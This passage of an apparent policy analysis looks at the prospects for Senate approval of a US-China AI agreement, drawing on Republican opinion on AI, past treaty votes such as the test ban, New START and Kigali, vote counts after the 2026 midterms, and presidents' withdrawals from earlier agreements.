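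Republican politicians are also more divided on AI than they were on climate policy. Climate policy became associated with Democrats, particularly Al Gore, so Republicans could oppose it without opposing their own leaders. Some of the AI industry's most prominent critics are Republican governors and senators. But opponents of climate policy also argued that limits would only help China, and Trump has already made that argument about AI.

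### Trump, China and Republicans in 2026

Trump has given his voters two different cues. He has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune. In September he agreed to an AI alert system with Xi but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. After meeting Xi again in November, he said "minimum guardrails" would be good.

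These positions are compatible if the guardrails leave American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. Bessent took roughly that position on 10 November, when he welcomed an exchange of testing methods but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Republican voters could accept an alert system and shared testing methods as part of winning the race with China. Trump's argument against slowing down would be much harder to reconcile with a cap on development or a mutual pause, and his opponents could quote it if he changed his mind.

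Republican politicians disagree over how much to restrict the AI industry. Politico's *Poll* (May 2026) describes the main disputes. Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to Trump's 2025 budget bill, but Senator Marsha Blackburn defeated the attempt, arguing that states should be able to protect people until Congress passes its own law. Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah, the White House opposed a Republican legislator's bill that would have required AI companies to be more open about safety.

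These disputes are about state laws and the power of technology companies, so they are an imperfect guide to votes on an agreement with China. Blackburn could want Tennessee to regulate AI and still reject a treaty that constrained American developers. Republican critics of the industry might accept limits on companies but distrust the Chinese government.

Republican voters are divided too. In the poll that Politico described, people who voted for Trump in 2024 split over whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, with 42% on each side and 16% unsure. Only 13% wanted the government to leave AI to the market, and about three in four wanted strict regulation or broad federal principles.

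Voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were less cautious about AI than his other voters. Among the other Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing speed, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Those who identified most closely with Trump were also closer to his position on AI, as Lenz's theory would predict, but the poll cannot show whether they adopted his view or supported him partly because they already agreed.

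Other evidence suggests that Trump has changed few minds so far. His plan relied on deregulation, but most of his voters wanted the government to act. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation did not fall between early 2026 and the summer. Many voters may not know Trump's position on regulation, or may not yet look to him for guidance on AI. A Senate fight over a treaty would make his position much better known.

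Trump's influence outside his party is weak. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. If an AI agreement became as partisan as cap and trade, his endorsement could win over Republicans and lose Democrats. But Democrats already have reasons to support an agreement that do not depend on him, as the letter from seventeen senators showed. They would be more likely to object that his agreement was too weak than to oppose having one.

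Most Republican voters accept regulation and many have no settled view on the risks, so supporters of an agreement can argue that a president these voters trust could persuade them to back it. Opponents can argue from the same figures that this president, or his successor, could turn them against it by saying that China would cheat.

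## Which agreements the Senate has approved and rejected

Senators, rather than persuadable voters, would vote on an AI agreement. Over the past fifty years, the Senate has rejected one treaty that about four in five Americans supported and approved others that few people had heard of. These votes are more direct evidence than polls for testing the claims about party division and public support, although none concerned AI.

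### Nine agreements since 1972

"Votes needed" in the table means two-thirds of the senators present that day, and "Democrats" includes independents who caucused with them. Pollsters did not ask about these treaties in a consistent way. The clearest figures are from June 1999 for the test ban and from a November 2010 CNN poll for New START.

| Agreement | Date and result | Votes needed | Party split | Public support |
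|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 3 August 1972, 88–2 | 60 | Against: 1 Democrat, 1 Conservative | – |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 27 May 1988, 93–5 | 66 | Against: 4 Republicans, 1 Democrat | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997, 74–26 | 67 | For: 45 Democrats, 29 Republicans. Against: 26 Republicans | – |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999, 48–51, one "present" | 67 | For: 44 Democrats, 4 Republicans. Against: 50 Republicans, 1 independent | 82% |
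| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 22 December 2010, 71–26 | 65 | For: 58 Democrats, 13 Republicans. Against: 26 Republicans | 73% |
| Disabilities convention | 4 December 2012, 61–38 | 66 | For: 53 Democrats, 8 Republicans. Against: 38 Republicans | – |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases | 21 September 2022, 69–27 | 64 | For: 48 Democrats, 21 Republicans. Against: 27 Republicans | – |
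| SALT II, on long-range nuclear weapons | Signed June 1979, no vote | – | – | – |
| Kyoto Protocol, on climate change | Signed November 1998, no vote | – | – | – |

Republican presidents won the largest majorities. Only two senators opposed Richard Nixon's ABM Treaty. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, reports that they thought it immoral to give up a way of defending Americans against nuclear attack. The Senate approved START I, which George H. W. Bush had signed, by 93 to 6 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992), and his son's Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0 in 2003 (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043*). New START received fewer yes votes than any earlier approved treaty of its kind, according to The Washington Times (2010), and was the first arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration that the Senate approved.

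This pattern fits the experimental finding that a hawk loses less support at home for making peace. The Chemical Weapons Convention also fits the pattern. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993, but nearly half of Republican senators voted against it when Bill Clinton sought their consent. However, no Republican president has won consent to a nuclear treaty since 2003, and the parties have moved further apart since then, so a Republican president today might not win such margins.

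The INF vote is the closest precedent for any treaty Donald Trump sends to the Senate that takes office in January 2027, because Ronald Reagan also faced a Democratic majority. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that Democrats were largely responsible for the treaty's timely approval, while conservative Republicans tried to prolong the fight. Even supporters had expected about ten no votes. The Senate spent five months on the treaty and found flaws that the administration had missed, so the secretary of state had to return to Geneva to settle them with the Soviet foreign minister.

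### SALT II and Kyoto

A president can avoid a Senate defeat by not seeking a vote. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone considering SALT II, and the Senate never took it up again. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that senators later voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a proposal in a spending bill that would have forced Reagan to respect key parts of the treaty. That was eleven votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve a treaty.

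In July 1997, before governments had finished negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution said that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period.

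The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, set no emissions limits for China, India or other developing countries. The Clinton administration said it would not send the protocol to the Senate until important developing countries agreed to take part, and George W. Bush cited the Senate's earlier 95–0 vote against such an agreement when he rejected the protocol in 2001.

Some Democrats among the 95 senators supported emissions cuts but voted for the resolution because they read it as advice to the negotiators. In doing so, they publicly accepted a condition that the final text did not meet. An AI agreement that bound American companies while leaving China's free would probably meet similar resistance from both parties. An agreement that bound both countries equally would avoid this objection, though senators could still doubt that China would comply.

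### How the test ban lost with 82% support

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear test explosions and set up 321 monitoring stations to detect them. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) cites a June 1999 poll in which 82% of Americans, including 80% of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate rejected it four months later. *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) called the vote the first time in the nuclear age that senators had turned down an arms control agreement. Kimball campaigned for the treaty, so his judgments of Republican motives should be read with some caution, but his account of events largely matches Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

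Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton sent him the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the ABM Treaty. His committee held no hearing on the test ban for two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings, and in September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up other Senate business.

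Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had by then asked his colleagues how they would vote and was fairly sure that the treaty would lose. He offered the Democrats a quick vote. If they refused, the treaty would probably have to wait until 2001 or later. They accepted, and on 1 October the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to vote as soon as 12 October. Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that if the treaty had to fail, the world should at least know who was responsible.

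Clinton's administration started its main campaign only after this. Supporters needed to win about 15 of the 20 to 25 senators they thought were undecided, but opponents had already been lobbying Republicans for weeks. Congress held three days of hearings, one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. According to Clinton's spokesman, the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the Senate floor.

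The hearings gave undecided senators reasons to vote no. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in American weapons would decline without tests. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories said the country was heading into "uncharted waters". They supported the treaty's permanent ban on testing only if Congress paid for their programme for maintaining weapons without tests and adopted six safeguards.

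Within days of agreeing to the vote, supporters could see they would lose. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it. But the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, so a single senator could block any change, and several conservatives did. Democrats then tried a procedural motion that needed only a simple majority. Lott withheld his approval, which made the motion a test of party loyalty, and it lost 55 to 45. At least 17 of the senators who signed the letter must therefore have voted against a motion that could have delayed the vote.

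Kimball blames the Senate's 1999 rejection of the test ban treaty on party politics and Republican hostility to Clinton after the Monica Lewinsky scandal. Lott said senators had rejected the treaty on its merits. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) records that many Republican opponents still wanted the United States to keep its own moratorium on testing and thought the Senate could approve a better treaty later. The vote on the motion supports Kimball's explanation, but later votes suggest that dislike of Clinton was not the whole reason. Seven Republicans who voted against the test ban, including Richard Lugar and Susan Collins, voted for New START in 2010 under another Democratic president.

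The public reaction was mild. In a poll taken just after the vote, 47% called the rejection a bad thing, 26% called it a good thing and 27% said neither or did not know. The June poll, which found 82% support for the treaty, had asked a different question, so support did not necessarily fall. But a senator who was afraid to oppose that majority in June had less reason to be by October. Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, ran an advertisement promising to bring the treaty back, then lost the 2000 election on other issues. No president has asked the Senate to vote on the treaty since.

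### How New START passed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Barack Obama had 58 Democrats in the Senate in late 2010, so he needed nine Republican votes if every senator was present. On 16 November Jon Kyl, who led the Republican negotiations over the treaty, said he did not think the Senate could finish with it before the new Congress met. Republicans had just gained seats, and one Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that the treaty would now require more concessions.

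Obama pressed for a vote in December without Kyl, and he seems to have been right not to wait. From January he would have had 53 Democrats, and three of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty were about to leave the Senate, so the same supporters would have provided only 63 of 100 votes.

All the Democrats voted for New START, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010). Many former officials of both parties and senior officers had endorsed the treaty, and Isaacs and Reif, in *New START Debate*, credited their agreement for its approval. John Kerry, who managed the treaty in the Senate, won the last Republican votes by accepting two amendments, according to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support*. John McCain championed one of these amendments but voted against the treaty, as the roll call in the Congressional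 Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows.

Some of the Republicans who voted for New START in 2010 had little to fear from their party's primary voters. Judd Gregg and George Voinovich were retiring, Robert Bennett had lost the Republican nomination in Utah, and Lisa Murkowski had just won re-election in Alaska as a write-in candidate after losing her primary. MPR News' *Senate ratifies nuke pact, delivering win to Obama* (2010) contrasted moderates who supported the treaty with possible presidential candidates who attacked it. Mitt Romney opposed it, while Scott Brown, who faced re-election in Democratic-leaning Massachusetts, voted for it.

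### How Kigali passed a polarized Senate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it without opposition in 1988. Manufacturers replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to extend the protocol to HFCs and cut their use by more than 80% over several decades. Algya (2022), in *The Kigali Amendment*, describes the amendment as the first climate treaty the Senate had approved in decades.

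The September 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment is evidence that a polarized Senate can still approve a treaty. The Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022) lists 69 senators in favour, 21 of them Republicans, including Mitch McConnell, the party's leader in the Senate, and Marco Rubio. These Republicans voted for a treaty that a Democratic president had sent, when climate policy was one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

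Congress had made the vote easier by passing the necessary law first. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, signed by Trump in December 2020, already required an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, told the Senate she supported the treaty because Congress had already acted. She said it needed no new legislation and gave regulators no new powers. *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (National Law Review, 2022) also concluded that the vote would have little direct legal effect in the United States.

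Business also wanted the treaty. Supporters ranged from NRDC, an environmental group, to the US Chamber of Commerce, according to NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs*. American manufacturers had developed substitutes for HFCs and stood to sell them abroad. Republican senators had urged Trump to submit the treaty during his first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022), but he never did.

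Senators raised China here too, voting 96 to 0 before the final vote for an amendment that declared China is not a developing country and required the secretary of state to propose that the protocol stop treating it as one. Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who asked for a roll call on the amendment, then voted against the treaty. So did John Barrasso, who had chaired the environment committee when it worked on the 2020 law. Some senators will support a domestic policy but still reject a treaty that commits the country to it.

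If this experience carries over to AI, which is an inference from one vote on refrigerants, Congress would do better to pass a testing law before a president asks the Senate to approve a testing treaty. Senators could then present the treaty as making China follow rules that American companies already followed. This would work less well for a limit on computing power or a mutual pause, because Congress would be unlikely to impose either on American companies unless it knew China would do the same.

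### Why a popular treaty can lose

The disabilities convention fell five votes short, although it had looked easier to ratify than Kigali. It drew on existing American law, and its supporters said that it would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, a disabled war veteran and former Republican leader, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. Homeschooling parents feared that the United Nations would interfere with their decisions, and their organisations urged them to call senators. Jerry Moran, a Republican from Dole's state of Kansas, had publicly supported the convention but voted against it.

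An organised minority like this can outweigh a much larger majority. A parent who believes that a treaty threatens her family may choose a senator on that issue alone, while a person who mildly approves of it rarely will. Suppose that 70% of a state's voters support an AI treaty and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it. In this hypothetical case, a senator who voted yes would gain 1.4% of the electorate and lose 3%, despite siding with most voters. AI treaties are vulnerable to this problem because few people who fear AI name it as a top issue.

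Primary elections add to the effect. Most states are safe for one party, so a senator's greatest electoral threat is often a challenger from his own party, and primary voters are fewer and more partisan than general-election voters. Lugar, the Republican most closely identified with New START, lost his 2012 primary in Indiana to a challenger who attacked him for working with Democrats. The treaty was only one of several complaints against Lugar, who was 80 years old and had served for 36 years, but other Republicans could see that supporting treaties had not protected him. Even senators who are leaving office do not always support treaties. Of the six Republicans who were retiring when the Senate voted on Kigali, three voted for it and three against.

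Political spending could matter more for an AI treaty than it did for most arms treaties. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards. It is hard to tell how much such spending changes votes, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. Its main effect may be to discourage undecided senators from taking positions that would attract hostile advertising.

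The industry also lobbies directly. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes trade groups campaigning against bills to tighten controls on chip exports. One group, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep one of the bills out of the annual defence bill, arguing that even the impression of greater government control over American technology would do harm. Republicans agreed to include it anyway, so the industry's lobbying can fail, at least when senators see a threat from China.

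Finally, a treaty takes time that the Senate could spend on judges, budgets or the president's other bills. Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), argued that this helps to explain why the United States joins some treaties late or not at all, even when it helped to write them. A president may decide not to submit a treaty, and a majority leader may decide not to schedule it, even though both support it. The Senate spent 18 days on the floor with the ABM Treaty in 1972. An AI treaty would have to compete for time with bills that matter more to voters, unless an accident had made it urgent.

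### How far foreign policy follows opinion

These obstacles make it easier for senators to ignore the public, but they do not show how often senators do so. Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page addressed this question in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), using surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations conducted every four years between 1974 and 2002. The surveys asked ordinary Americans, government officials, business leaders, labour leaders and foreign policy experts many of the same questions. Jacobs and Page tested which group's opinions best predicted those of officials after accounting for the opinions of the other groups.

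Leaders of internationally oriented businesses had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller influence, and the general public had considerably less than business or experts except in particular conditions. The study warned that business might influence the experts too. It measured what officials said they wanted, not how senators voted on treaties, and the influence of groups whose views often move together is hard to separate. Still, the findings fit the Senate's record. The Senate approved Kigali, which business supported, and rejected the test ban, which had the support of the public and most weapons scientists but little organised business support.

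Page's earlier paper with Robert Shapiro, *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), suggests the opposite. It examined several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two-thirds of cases, and only slightly less often on foreign policy than on domestic policy. But this method does not account for the influence of business and experts, so it might attribute policy changes to voters when leaders had shifted both opinion and policy.

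Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) avoided that problem with an experiment. They gave members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical military crisis and randomly varied whether they learned that the public supported using force. Members who learned of public support were much more willing to use force, and members expected ignoring the public to hurt them politically. Voters pay far more attention to war than to treaties, and Israeli parties differ from American ones, so senators would probably respond less to polls on an AI agreement. But the experiment shows that politicians respond to public opinion when they think voters are paying attention.

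If Jacobs and Page's finding applies to AI, the companies' position would matter more than the size of the public majority. The companies disagree, so senators will hear business arguments on both sides. Roll Call reports that Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the chip bills.

### Counting votes for an AI treaty

If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 50 Democrats in an evenly divided Senate would need 17 Republicans to join them. For most of 2026, the Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*), so a treaty backed by every Democrat would have needed 20 Republicans.

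Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms and will have 56 when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That figure includes two senators who caucus with the party but are not members (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 56 voted for an AI treaty, it would still need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four.

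The past votes show how demanding that is:

| Treaty | Republicans in favour, of those voting | Result if the same share of 44 Republicans joined 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 29 of 55 (53%) | 79 votes, passes |
| Test ban (1999) | 4 of 54 (7%) | 59 votes, fails |
| New START (2010) | 13 of 39 (33%) | 71 votes, passes |
| Disabilities convention (2012) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 64 votes, fails |
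| Kigali Amendment (2022) | 21 of 48 (44%) | 75 votes, passes |

An AI treaty would therefore need more Republican support than the disabilities convention had, but less than New START had. Absences could slightly reduce the number of votes it needs. If ten Republicans stayed away to avoid voting either for the treaty or against a president who supported it, 60 votes would be enough, and four Republicans could supply the votes still missing.

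However, the midterms also removed some of the Republicans most likely to support an AI treaty. Six of the nine seats that Democrats gained had belonged in 2022 to Republicans who voted for Kigali, namely Collins, Joni Ernst, Lindsey Graham, Cindy Hyde-Smith, Rob Portman and Thom Tillis. Hyde-Smith lost to Scott Colom in Mississippi, as PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported. At most nine of the 21 Republicans who supported Kigali can sit in the new Senate. If all nine and every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would have 65 votes, two short of the number it needs. Murkowski will be the only one of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START still in the Senate.

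A Democratic majority would also control the committee and the calendar, so no Republican chairman could block hearings as Helms did. But until January 2029 only Trump could send the Senate a treaty. His support might bring in more than 11 Republicans, many of whom would find it hard to oppose him.

The count also depends on every Democrat voting yes, which is far from certain. The main evidence of Democratic support is the 23 September letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, which 17 Democrats and no Republicans signed. The signers wrote that safety incidents had shown the danger of releasing untested models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. IANS reported that they judged existing safeguards in both countries insufficient and cited US-Soviet nuclear agreements as proof that rivals can check each other's compliance. They also said that Congress should continue with domestic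 rules during the talks.

Thirty Democratic senators did not sign the letter, but this does not show that they opposed it. Some may never have been asked, and others may have preferred different wording. House Democrats had sent a similar letter five days earlier, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

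On the day Van Hollen's group wrote to Trump, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to take a harder line with China. At a news conference, Schumer accused him of negotiating away export controls and giving China the technology "it needs to win the AI race". Elizabeth Warren, who had signed the letter, stood beside Schumer, so a senator can want both safety talks with China and tighter controls on chips.

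Tighter controls also have the Republican support that the letter lacked. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar one by 42 votes to 0. Pete Ricketts, another Republican, sponsored a bill with Schumer on chipmaking machines. Cotton and Ricketts want to deny China technology and may have no interest in an agreement with it. But a treaty limiting computing power would need a way to locate chips, so tracking could serve both purposes.

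Loosening chip controls to win China's signature would put votes at risk in both parties. Each Democrat who voted no would have to be replaced by a Republican, so if six did, a treaty would again need 17 Republicans.

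## What became of agreements when presidents changed

A later president could withdraw the United States from an AI agreement, whether or not it had needed the Senate's consent. Since 2001, Republican presidents have withdrawn from five major agreements on arms control and climate, one of them twice. Donald Trump has given notice that the country will leave a sixth. No Democratic president withdrew from a comparable agreement in those years.

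| Agreement | How the United States joined | Who left, and when it took effect | Main reason given | Notice | Opinion on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty, signed by Nixon in 1972 | George W. Bush, June 2002 | It blocked defences against new missile threats | Six months | 58% for, 31% against |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, made by Obama in 2015 | Trump, May 2018 | It was too weak and would expire | None | 29% for, 63% against |
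| INF Treaty | Article II treaty, signed by Reagan in 1987 | Trump, August 2019 | Russia had broken it | Six months | About two-thirds against |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty, signed by George H. W. Bush in 1992 | Trump, November 2020 | Russia had restricted flights | Six months | No prominent poll |
| Paris Agreement | Sole executive agreement, by Obama in 2016 and Biden in 2021 | Trump, November 2020 and January 2026 | It was unfair to the American economy | One year | 21% for, 52% against (2025) |
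| UN climate convention | Article II treaty, signed by George H. W. Bush in 1992 | Trump, due in February 2027 | It was contrary to American interests | One year | No prominent poll |

Republican presidents had signed four of the six agreements, and the Senate had approved all four, so these exits were not simply one party undoing the other's work.

### Three arms control treaties

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country facing such defences would build more missiles to get through them. Bush took office in 2001 ready to leave the treaty. Halperin's *Modest Support for Missile Defense, No Panic on China* discussed a Pew poll from that year in which Americans favoured missile defence by 51% to 38%. But when they had to choose, 53% thought arms control treaties protected the country better and 34% preferred missile defence. Halperin believed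 that allied opposition and an understanding of public opinion had held back the officials who wanted to leave early.

After the attacks of 11 September, Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states". He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The treaty allowed either side to leave only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, so the United States cited the spread of missiles and of weapons of mass destruction in its diplomatic notes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notes.

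A few days later, Ipsos asked 1,000 adults about the decision. According to *America Speaks Out On War Against Terrorism Issues*, 79% of Republicans, 48% of independents and 41% of Democrats agreed with it. Bush was extremely popular at the time, so the answers may partly reflect trust in him. Even so, this was the only one of these exits that a majority of the public supported in a prominent poll. Thirty-two members of the House sued to stop the withdrawal, but a district judge dismissed the case, relying partly on *Goldwater v. Carter*.

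The INF Treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and tried to bring it back into compliance. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the treaty and gave formal notice the following February. NATO allies agreed that Russia was in breach. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

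In a 2019 survey by Steven Kull's programme at the University of Maryland, about two-thirds of respondents, including a majority of Republicans, wanted to stay in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and keep working on the problem with Russia. Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty six months after giving notice.

The Open Skies Treaty, which had 34 members by 2020, allowed them to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. In 2019 Congress tried to slow any US exit by passing a law that required 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of withdrawal. Trump's administration announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty and gave notice the next day. The Justice Department later argued that the law was unconstitutional, and no court ruled on it. Joe Biden,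 who had criticised the exit as a candidate, decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

### Two agreements without Senate consent

The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave inspectors access in return for sanctions relief. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked the State Department why the copy sent to Congress had no signatures. In a reply quoted by Lawfare, the department said the deal reflected "political commitments" and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

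A 2015 law let Congress vote to disapprove the Iran nuclear deal, but only 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the number needed. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, sided with the Republicans. Obama could therefore go ahead even though a majority of the Senate opposed the deal.

On 8 May 2018, Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which had no notice period. He called the deal one-sided and objected that its limits would expire, though UN inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. ICJ's *Annexes to the Application Instituting Proceedings* (2018) includes Trump's order ending participation in the deal. The United States responded to a preliminary ruling in the case by giving notice that it would leave the friendship treaty too.

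CNN (2018) reported that 63% of Americans opposed leaving the Iran nuclear deal and 29% supported leaving. An earlier CNN poll, described in JTA's *Two-thirds of Americans back staying in the Iran deal*, found that 67% favored staying in October 2017. That question described the deal as preventing Iran from developing nuclear weapons and didn't mention sanctions relief, which probably raised support for staying. Pew Research Center (2018) found that more people disapproved of the deal than approved of it at about the same time as the 2018 CNN poll. These results are compatible because a person can dislike an agreement and still think leaving it would be worse.

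The pressure on Trump to withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal came mostly from politicians and officials who had opposed it from the start, not from Republican voters. Pew found that 53% of Republicans and those leaning Republican disapproved of the deal in spring 2018, down from 73% in September 2015. In CNN's poll, only 51% of Republicans wanted to withdraw.

*Elements of Its Own Demise*, a 2019 paper from George Mason University, makes the most direct argument that legal form was to blame for the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal. It argues that the Obama administration's choice of a political commitment over a treaty was one of the early decisions that led to the exit. But Obama could not realistically have got a treaty through the Senate. His secretary of state, John Kerry, told a House committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore", and 58 senators opposed the deal.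 Treaty status might not have saved the deal either, since Trump left two Senate-approved arms treaties in the two and a half years after the exit.

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after Trump withdrew from it, then began to exceed them. When Biden tried to restore the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed.

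The Paris Agreement was easier to revive. Each country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and updates the target every five years. The targets are not legally binding. On the last day of negotiations in December 2015, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a passage on rich countries' emission cuts, because a binding duty would have strengthened the case for a Senate vote. Obama accepted the agreement in 2016 without asking Congress. His lawyers could point to the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved, and to existing pollution laws.

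Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but no country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, so the exit became final only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days. Trump began a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. The official notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), gives its effective date as 27 January 2026.

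Most Americans opposed both withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. PBS reported in 2017 that less than a third supported the decision, and that 52% worried it would hurt the economy while 18% expected it to help. In January 2025, an AP-NORC Center (2025) poll of 1,147 adults found 52% against withdrawal, 21% for it and 26% neither for nor against. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs had found 69% for staying in 2024. The difference comes mostly from the middle option in the AP-NORC poll, where 71% of those who took a side opposed leaving.

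The Chicago Council found that 88% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 50% of Republicans wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement. Republican support had dipped in 2017, when Trump announced the first exit, and again in January 2021. These dips fit Lenz's account of voters following their leaders. Yet after years of Trump's criticism, half of Republicans still favoured the agreement he was about to leave again.

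### The climate convention the Senate approved

The Paris Agreement was made under a larger treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The convention has few hard obligations, and American negotiators had made sure that its emissions aim was not legally binding. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote with no opposition, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Trump kept the United States in it throughout his first term.

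On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the convention. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says he did so because they no longer served American interests. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), says a review of further agreements was still under way.

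At first it was unclear whether the United States would formally withdraw from the UNFCCC, because Trump's order defined leaving a UN body as ending participation and funding. The government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027. No other country has ever announced it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

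A president who dislikes an agreement can do a good deal of damage to it without leaving. Just Security notes that in 2025, while still formally a member, the United States stayed away from important meetings and failed to submit a compulsory report on its greenhouse gas emissions.

The withdrawal also makes it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, since only parties to the convention can join it. Two treaty law specialists writing in Just Security think that the Senate's 1992 consent, which no senator opposed, still stands and that a later president could rejoin the convention on that basis. Nobody has tested this. If they are wrong, a president might need 67 Senate votes or an ordinary law to rejoin the convention.

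### New START's extension and expiry

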